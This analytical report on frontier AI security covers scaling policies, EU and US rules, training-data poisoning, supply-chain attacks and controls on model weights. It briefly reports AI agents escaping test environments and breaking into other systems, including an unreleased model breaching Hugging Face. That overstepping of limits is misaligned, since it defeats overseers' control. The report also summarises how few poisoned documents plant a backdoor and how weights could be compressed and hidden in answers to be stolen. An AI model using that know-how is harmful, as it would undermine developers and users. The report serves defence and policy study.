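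Anthropic has loosened its main promise. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI, says this included pausing if the measures weren't ready before a model reached the next level. The third version, announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security at roughly SL4 is in the second group. Anthropic calls its own plans for improving security public goals "rather than hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its progress against them.

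Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances. This argument has some force for theft, since a thief who can take an equally capable model from a poorly guarded rival gains little from breaking into Anthropic. But it fails for the developer with the best model, because the thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic partly allows for this. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In a close race, though, no company is likely to have such evidence. The argument also doesn't apply to tampering, because a rival's poor security doesn't make a poisoned model safer for Anthropic's users.

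*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, lists plans to halt development among the features such policies share. Such a plan requires no sacrifice from a developer until a model reaches the threshold, so OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is useful evidence.

### OpenAI reaches a threshold without a standard

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. A model at this level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls for such a model.

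OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, and let other work continue. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption and protection of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that engineers had not yet moved to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

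OpenAI served the purpose of its promise when it stopped work that failed the new requirements, at what it called great cost and delay. But the promise was to halt until the standard existed, and some of the work continued while OpenAI was still defining the requirements. Outsiders had no standard fixed in advance against which to judge the result. It would have been easier for everyone if OpenAI had written the requirements in the sixteen months after April 2025, when it had a threshold but no model near it.

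In a separate incident that added to the pressure, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the two events. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

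### What the EU's Code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to meet the security goal they have set themselves. Under Commitment 6, they must protect their models and the physical infrastructure around them throughout the lifecycle, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release stay acceptable. They must implement the technical measures in the Code's fourth appendix or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

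Signatories may phase these measures in as a model's abilities grow. An early checkpoint that can barely write a sentence doesn't need as much protection as the finished model. A developer could abuse this freedom to put off expensive work, but other parts of the Code limit the delay. Signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. For each risk with defined tiers of capability, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Together, these duties effectively set a schedule for the security work, so a developer that forecasts a dangerous ability months ahead can hardly claim that it had no time to prepare.

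The commitment has one large exemption. It doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly available weights, because a thief could simply download the better one. Three problems remain:

- Models can be better at some things and worse at others. The text of the commitment doesn't say how to treat a model that is weaker overall than a public one but stronger in biology.
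- The reasoning only concerns theft. Someone who poisons a mediocre model with ten million users can do harm that no downloadable model makes any easier.
- A developer that relaxes its security for an exempt model may keep that model on the same network as its successor, which isn't exempt.

It therefore makes sense to use the exemption to save effort on protecting a particular file, after checking what else an intruder could reach from it.

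Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The security part must state the security goal, describe every mitigation, explain how the mitigations meet the goal, and justify any departure from the appendix. The explanation should cover how far the mitigations align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example. The report must also include available findings from outside security reviewers and describe any new or updated mitigations the developer plans for models over the next six months.

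Samwald and colleagues in effect ask for an assurance case as well as a list of measures. The AI Office receives the developer's general framework within five business days of the developer confirming it, but that document describes security only at a high level. The detailed account comes later and can arrive after months of internal use.

### Enforcement in Europe and the United States

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against their providers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its market access, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

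The Commission's first major cases under the Act may concern events before release. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Code would require developers to secure a model well before the Commission could penalise them for failing to do so.

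California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and sets no minimum level of security. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents human oversight, and send the state summaries of these assessments. OpenAI follows this closely, applying its compliance processes to released models and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

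As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach, including the duty for developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Under both laws, a developer that publishes modest security plans and carries them out is safer from prosecution than one that publishes ambitious plans and falls short. Disclosure still helps because customers, journalists and rivals can compare what companies publish, but it gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

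The federal government has focused on getting access to models shortly before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result works like licensing. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Developers therefore can't plan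 their security around the framework, and 30 days would also be too short to rebuild a data centre.

### Protection before release

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, said in an October 2026 statement on best practice that risks now emerge during development. Developers' engineers and agents already use a model at that stage, often with fewer restrictions than customers will have.

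The company frameworks cover this period unevenly. Google applies its security levels to further development as well as release. But for dangerous abilities that people might misuse, it requires safeguards on the model's behaviour only for external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to handle misuse by staff. For AI research and misalignment, it extends these safeguards to high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build security infrastructure. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. This is useful to outsiders, but the analysis may come after a month of use and doesn't itself add any protection.

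OpenAI's new August rules go further in one respect. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at or above the level of Sol, an earlier and less capable model than Astra. It expects staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watches. This substantial added cost helps explain why companies prefer to wait for evidence that a model needs such protection.

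Waiting is safe only if the protection can be ready in time. Suppose Hollin, the fictional developer from the previous section, will finish training its next model in March, give it to its own engineers in April and release it in September. Protection that began at release would not cover training or the five months of internal use. Now suppose it is January, and Hollin's forecasters think the model could reach a biological weapons threshold at any time between April and October. Vetting the staff who handle weights would take three months, moving the weights to a system that requires two people's approval five months, and building a secure room at its own data centre fourteen months.

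If Hollin starts everything at once, it will finish vetting just in time for the earliest date in the forecast. The new system will be ready two months after that date, but four months before the latest one. The room will be late for every date in the forecast. Hollin can't fix this by improving its tests, since even a perfect test in April would only show that building should have started in February of the previous year.

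The team can train the model later, keep it at one site and let fewer people and agents use it until the protection is ready, or accept the gap and record who approved it. Keeping the model at one site is the cheapest option that reduces the risk, although it will inconvenience the 85 people who run experiments. Hollin could also have ordered the room a year earlier, based on a rough forecast. If the model had turned out weaker than expected, the company would have paid for the room before it needed one. That would be a significant loss for a small developer, but it could use the room for its next model, whereas it can't recover stolen weights.

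The different lead times suggest different triggers. Hollin can wait for an alert threshold before it shortens access lists or tightens monitoring, because it can do both within days. Vetting and new software take longer, so it has to start them early enough to finish by the earliest date in its forecast. It should plan buildings around the models it expects to have in two or three years, even though it can't test those models yet.

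## Protecting data, code and research knowledge during training

Even before there are finished weights to steal, an attacker could alter a developer's training data and code, or take research that a rival could use in its own models. If someone alters the data, the resulting fault becomes part of the weights and carries over into every version built on them.

### How poisoned data changes a model

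Most of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An outsider can therefore poison the data without access to the developer's systems, as a researcher did by planting text for DeepSeek's R1.

The most worrying form of poisoning is the backdoor. The model learns to behave in a certain way when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Without the trigger it behaves normally, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

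Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, to poison a model. Large models would then have been safer than small ones, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to plant more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or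 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data to train it to write gibberish after a trigger.

A data-poisoning study compared what each model wrote with and without a trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

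The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, the attack would have needed around 155,000 such documents. A developer would also struggle to find the 250 documents by reading a sample of the data. If ordinary documents were about the same length, the dataset would hold roughly 155 million of them, and a team that read 100,000 at random would have a 15% chance of finding at least one of the 250.

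An outsider could easily plant a few hundred documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). That study examines a much wider route, the many websites that let visitors add text to their pages. An attacker can put material on these sites without owning them or breaking into them.

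The 250-document result is limited to a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is a nuisance and far from catastrophic, and to models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would require more documents. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

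In fine-tuning, the researchers again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, so an attacker could try to get hired by one.

### What later experiments added

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of these gaps. They poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, then used only clean data to train each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this training, and when the trigger appeared, the agent would produce a command that gave the attacker control of what ran on the user's machine.

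The team poisoned 0.1% of the training data and gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own files might contain, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they scored as well on capability tests as models trained without poisoned data.

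In this experiment, 0.1% of the training data was 100 million tokens, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues used, so the 92.7% doesn't show that 250 documents could do the same. But the largest model still produced the command some of the time when the poison fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. The success rate rose with size across all three models, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters, so the trend is too short to predict a frontier model's vulnerability.

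The share of poisoned data still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share of the data, ε, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text compared with a clean model. The rise was roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. By this measure, a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of tokens do almost no damage. A developer who monitors a model's overall quality would therefore notice broad damage but miss a backdoor.

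### Records and checks on the data

The first defence is a provenance record showing where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it, who processed it and when the model trained on it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security for language models, recommends such records together with cryptographic signatures, which let a developer confirm that data came from its stated source. Records help a developer exclude sources it has no reason to trust, but they don't help much when a stranger has written on a trusted site, because the record will correctly list that site as the source.

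Records of what a model trained on, and when, are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose that in February, during a training run, Hollin learns that a website it copied in the autumn contained planted text. Hollin can see from its records that the model first trained on pages from that site on 9 January. It can remove the pages and restart from a checkpoint saved on 8 January, losing about a month of work. Without the records, it would have to restart from the beginning or hope that later training had weakened the effect.

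The next defence is to check stored data for tampering. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, then recomputes it before training and compares the two. A mismatch would reveal edits made by an intruder or employee while the dataset was in storage. The check cannot detect data that was already poisoned when the developer collected it, because the hashes will still match.

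Developers therefore also filter data by its content. These filters can find gibberish, but a careful attacker writes examples that look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that search for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of the setups found no poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoned data could survive filtering even when the filters' operators knew the exact attack and its target. Filtering is still worth doing because it takes few resources and stops careless attackers, but a filter's failure to find poisoned examples is weak evidence that the data is clean.

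### Checks on the code

An attacker who can change the training code may not need to poison any data. One altered line could switch off a filter or change how the reward model scores answers. Developers guard against this by requiring a second person to approve every change before it runs. Review stops an insider who acts alone and catches many honest mistakes. It is much weaker against two people working together or a harmful change that looks like a routine improvement. Training software also depends on a lot of code from outside the company, which reviewers rarely read.

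Programmers call outside code of this kind a dependency. They download it in packages, often automatically, and each package may bring in others. To vet its dependencies, a developer can fix the exact version of each package, scan it for known problems, and refuse any release less than, say, a week old. The wait gives others time to discover a malicious release. It doesn't help against one that stays hidden for longer, and it can delay an urgent security fix unless the developer allows exceptions.

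OpenAI needed these controls twice in the spring of 2026. On 31 March, attackers hijacked the account that publishes Axios, a popular code library unrelated to the news outlet, and released two poisoned versions. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that one version ran inside the automated process that signs the company's Mac apps. This process had access to the certificate that shows customers an app is genuine. OpenAI thought the attackers had probably failed to get the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It blamed a mistake in the configuration of the process, which didn't specify an exact version of one component or set a minimum age for new packages.

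OpenAI then sped up its work on dependency controls, including a minimum age for packages. It was still rolling them out in May when a second attack came through another library, TanStack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malicious package got onto two employees' devices, neither of which yet had the settings that would have blocked it. The attackers reached some of the internal code repositories the employees could use and took a small number of credentials. OpenAI also had to replace its apps' signing certificates, which were kept in those repositories. It brought in an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or taken its intellectual property.

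OpenAI had already chosen the right control for vetting dependencies, but two machines without it were enough to allow a compromise. Anyone judging a developer's claim to vet its dependencies should ask how many of its machines, including laptops, enforce that control.

The last defence is to sign checkpoints. When the training system saves a checkpoint, it attaches a digital signature made with a secret key. The system that later loads the checkpoint rejects any file whose signature doesn't match, so it won't load weights that someone has swapped or edited in between. Signing can't reveal a backdoor that the model had already learned, because the developer will have signed the poisoned weights. It also fails if an attacker obtains the key. The incident involving OpenAI's certificates, which were for apps rather than models, shows why a signing key shouldn't be kept where ordinary developer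 accounts can reach it.

A developer's security also depends on that of its suppliers. In the same spring, an attack through the LiteLLM library led to a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta paused its work with the firm. The breach may have exposed some of the methods leading developers use to train their models (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). If so, the developers' research knowledge leaked through a network they didn't control.

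### What algorithmic insights are worth

RAND cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that stole a year's worth of insights could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. Stolen insights can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards, unlike stolen weights, which provide only one model. Using the insights requires chips, data and good engineers, so most criminals couldn't do it themselves, but they could sell the insights to someone better equipped.

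An important insight may fit into a few sentences. RAND's experts pointed out that even the idea behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. RAND studied the problem with 20 specialists through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews, and published the results in July 2026. Most of the 44 attack vectors in the study come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Six are new, including former employees, people reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation.

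The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from amateurs with $1,000 to the most capable states. An amateur could succeed because many leaks require only an employee who says too much at a conference or a party. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND combined into a five-point scale, so a high score mostly reflects agreement that an attack is feasible. Unlike the scores in the study of weights, it doesn't give the attack's chance of success.

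### Five levels of protection for insights

RAND proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop attackers of the grade with the same number. These levels build on protection of the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into parts and letting each person see only the parts they need.

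| Level | How the developer divides research | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Intrusion detection on the network and key devices |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Labels on sensitive files; software that blocks leaks; no personal devices for AI research |
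| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; at least two people needed to open the most sensitive insights | Networks with no outside connection; strict rules on foreign travel; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Vetting to government standards; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

RAND thinks most frontier developers could start on the first three levels now. The fourth and fifth can take years to prepare and may need government help. Internal AI tools create a new problem at every level. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show an engineer work from a compartment they aren't allowed to access, so the developer has to give the assistant the same access limits as the person using it.

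### The theft of Google's trade secrets

An insider can steal confidential research with ordinary tools. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment put the total at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding was offered the job of chief technology officer at one Chinese company and founded another, which planned to train large models. He copied the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left.

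In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft counts stood and carried up to ten years each, but in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

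Developers can't rely on the law to deter this kind of theft, especially when the thief can leave the country. Ding's case took two and a half years from the first indictment to the sentence, and punishment can't undo what a rival has already learned. ISL3 includes software that blocks uploads to personal accounts, which targets the route Ding used. Compartments might also have reduced what he could copy, depending on how much of it he needed for his job, but neither measure would have stopped him from leaving with what he remembered.

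### What compartments cost research

RAND expects security measures to noticeably burden developers from ISL3 upwards, and to change how they work altogether at the two highest levels. AI researchers often apply ideas from one area to another, which is difficult if they can't see their colleagues' work. They may also repeat failed experiments that nobody could tell them about. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a given company. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, while most experts from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states.

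Strict compartmentalisation may hinder safety research more than other work. Someone investigating a suspected backdoor has to compare the training data, the code and the model's behaviour, but a different team may control each of these. Measures that make theft harder would then also make poisoning harder to find. Researchers studying why a model deceives its users face a similar problem if they can't learn how its developer trained it.

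Secrecy can also keep useful safety methods from other developers. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's preferences between its answers, a technique that a thief could have used to improve every later model if they had obtained it before its publication. But the technique also made models follow human intentions better, and the whole field could use it because its inventors published it in 2017. A developer that kept all its training methods secret would have withheld this one too. RAND deliberately lets developers decide which insights to protect, and there is a good case for publishing methods that mainly make models safer.

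As a compromise, Hollin could divide its research into data selection, training methods and chip software, so that an engineer who leaves can take only part of the recipe. It could then give four safety researchers access to all three compartments, provided they work in pairs on machines that can't send files out. Those four would become the company's most attractive targets for bribery, and Hollin would have to watch them most closely. At ISL5, even this arrangement would break the rules for the top compartments. Investigators in each one would have to exchange findings without the underlying details, and could easily miss a fault that shows up only when the details are combined.

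## Controlling access to the model weights

A finished model is a set of very large files, and anyone who can read them can copy them. The Code of Practice addresses this danger in three appendices, which cover the files (4.2), the software through which people and programs use them (4.3), and insiders (4.4). RAND's benchmark for SL3, the level intended to stop criminal groups and insiders, covers much of the same material but often gives numbers where the Code gives only an objective.

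The order of the work matters because a developer can't encrypt a copy of the weights that it has forgotten, and requiring approval for each use achieves little if dozens of people can read the disk directly.

### Finding the copies and cutting their number

The Code starts with a secure internal register of every device and place where the developer stores weights. It has to include checkpoints, backups, fine-tuned variants and compressed versions, because a thief could use any of them. Each entry should also name an owner, a reason for keeping the copy and a date for deleting it, or copies will accumulate that nobody is willing to delete.

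People forget to report copies, so the security team also has to search the network for them. At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies on the internal network if the developer regularly searches for them and applies the same rules to them. At SL3, the developer may keep weights in only a few centrally managed places, such as one for training, one for research and one for the public service, and researchers can't make their own copies. The developer also can't use the machines that hold the weights for less secure work or, in a rented data centre, share them with other customers. The Code also calls for an alert when anyone copies weights to a device that the company doesn't manage.

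Hollin, the fictional developer, expects its first full search to find three copies of the weights, but it finds eleven. Two of the extra copies are backups, one is the old checkpoint on the test machine, and researchers made the other five to avoid waiting for the shared machines. Hollin deletes the checkpoint, the researchers' copies and one backup, which leaves four. The researchers now have to queue, and if the queue gets too long they will look for a way to make copies again. Hollin therefore needs to buy more shared capacity as well as ban private copies.

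### Encrypting the files and guarding the keys

Samwald and colleagues call for encryption with at least 256-bit security whenever the developer stores or moves weights. The keys belong on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can use a key without revealing it. Someone who steals a disk or taps a cable then gets only scrambled data. If the key were in an ordinary file on the same server, an intruder could take both the key and the encrypted weights.

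However, the weights have to be readable while the model runs. The Code lets the developer decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents. This keeps readable copies off the disks, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the running machine and can read the memory or get the chip to decrypt the files. Once the encryption is sound, the security of the weights depends mainly on which people and programs can get them decrypted.

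### Named permission and a second approver

Under Appendix 4.3, the developer explicitly authorises each person and program that needs the weights, enforces this with multi-factor authentication, and checks the list at least every six months. An engineer who changes teams the day after a review could therefore keep unneeded access to the weights for half a year. RAND's SL3 benchmark is stricter because all permissions expire unless someone renews them. The six-monthly check can then catch mistakes instead of being the main way to remove people.

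RAND also suggests how many people should have each kind of access. Up to 20 may copy the weights, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them in an environment that limits what comes out. The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the total falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

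Appendices 4.2 to 4.4 don't mention approval by a second person, even though the industry widely recommends it. With this control, a thief who has stolen one employee's login still has to deceive or corrupt a second employee. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic described a similar control for anyone who needs access to weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person authorises the request at the time. The permission then expires automatically.

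The control becomes a formality if the second person approves everything, or if two colleagues always approve each other's requests. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Approvers also need enough detail to recognise a request they should refuse. On Hollin's form, the requester lists the file, the destination, the amount of data and the time needed, and the request goes to someone on another team. When an engineer requests all two terabytes to investigate a fault in one layer of the model, the approver can see that the request is too broad.

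It must also be impossible to bypass the approval. RAND warns about a "force submit" button and about staff who can open the files directly instead of using the official tool.

### Using the weights without copying them

Most people who work on a model need to query or adjust it, which they can do without reading its weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore bars even authorised users from reading the full weights file, except in an isolated room. It describes three kinds of hardened interface.

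A small set of reviewed functions is enough for most staff. A function that takes text and returns text covers ordinary use. Researchers who fine-tune the model can have two more. One takes inputs and returns the outputs of the model's last layer. The other takes gradients, which show how those outputs should change, and works backwards through the model to return the gradients of the inputs.

Researchers who need to run unreviewed code can do so on a machine that holds the weights, provided that very little data can leave it. RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. For the most flexible work, researchers can use an isolated room, where they can read the weights freely on computers with no outside connection and security staff stop anyone from bringing storage devices in or out.

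It is hard to tell whether a function lets someone extract the weights. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone could copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. An engineer can also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function, the formula that scores its output. The Code requires the security team to review such interfaces thoroughly, or to check them automatically to the highest standard used for other sensitive code. An automated check for known programming errors would probably pass both functions, since neither contains a bug.

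### Limiting what can leave

Model weights are much larger than anything most employees need to send out of the building, so a developer can make theft harder by limiting outbound data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that an attacker can't steal more than 10 gigabytes if only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre.

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy out Hollin's two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes. If Hollin limited outbound traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take about 23 days.

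A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights. Models still work fairly well with four bits per weight instead of sixteen, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking a model with 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold, then retraining the damaged copy on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount in its original training. Afterward, its score on a broad test of knowledge was only 1.6% lower than the original's. That model was very small, and the paper's test on a model with 70 billion parameters measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Larger models seemed easier to compress, though, so Hollin would be unwise to assume that a thief must transfer the full two terabytes.

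The table applies these ratios to Hollin. Its last column uses Brown and colleagues' formula, in which a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Here p, the defender's fixed chance of noticing the theft each day, is 5%.

| Size of the stolen copy | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Thief's chance of success at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (full size) | 27 minutes | 23 days | 30% |
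| 500 gigabytes (a quarter) | 7 minutes | 6 days | 74% |
| 125 gigabytes (a sixteenth) | 100 seconds | 35 hours | 93% |

If nobody watched the traffic, p would be zero and every theft would succeed, so the limit would only delay the thief. If the team had an even chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief would almost never get the full-size copy out but would succeed with the smallest one about 37% of the time. Someone must also have the authority to cut the connection at any hour, because a theft that takes 35 hours could finish over a weekend. The formula keeps p fixed, although a real thief could send less each day to attract less attention.

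Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025 and combined them with detection and blocking. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed. It also said setting the limits had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

### Why a public service makes the limit harder to set

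A training cluster may need less than 1 megabyte a second, but a public service has to send answers to customers all day. Suppose Hollin has five million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, the average that Brown and colleagues assume. At about 3 kilobytes a page, Hollin would send 150 gigabytes a day, or 1.7 megabytes a second. It would have to set the limit above the rate in the table to keep the service running, and an ordinary day's answers would be larger than the smallest stolen copy. Images, voice and video would make the total much higher.

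A total limit is therefore not enough, and Hollin also has to check what it sends. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves the server to a request that came in, and checking the model's outputs. A thief would then have to hide pieces of the weights inside real answers to accounts they control. With 5,000 accounts and a tenth of the text available for hidden data, the thief would get 15 megabytes a day and need about 23 years to take the 125-gigabyte copy. The checks slow the theft far more than the total limit does, but only if the thief can't bypass the part of the system that performs them.

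RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different systems. RAND suggests that at SL4, the data leaving a protected setup each year should total no more than about 5% of the weights' size. For Hollin that would be 100 gigabytes, less than its answers take up in a day. Hollin would need about 550 separate setups to serve its customers within that limit, each with another copy of the weights to guard, whereas a research cluster could manage with one.

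Even a limit of 100 gigabytes a year would allow a copy of the weights, compressed to a sixteenth of its original size, to leave in fifteen months. RAND anticipated this and advised developers to set the limit as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size. Better compression of legitimate text would allow tighter limits, since ordinary language usually compresses better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests letting the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full text for the customer.

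### Protecting the weights while the model runs

Confidential computing protects model weights in memory while the model runs, when ordinary encryption leaves them readable. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA's AI chips. The processor encrypts the sealed area's memory with keys that are unavailable to the operating system. The AI chips start in their own confidential computing mode, and the hardware encrypts the links between all of them.

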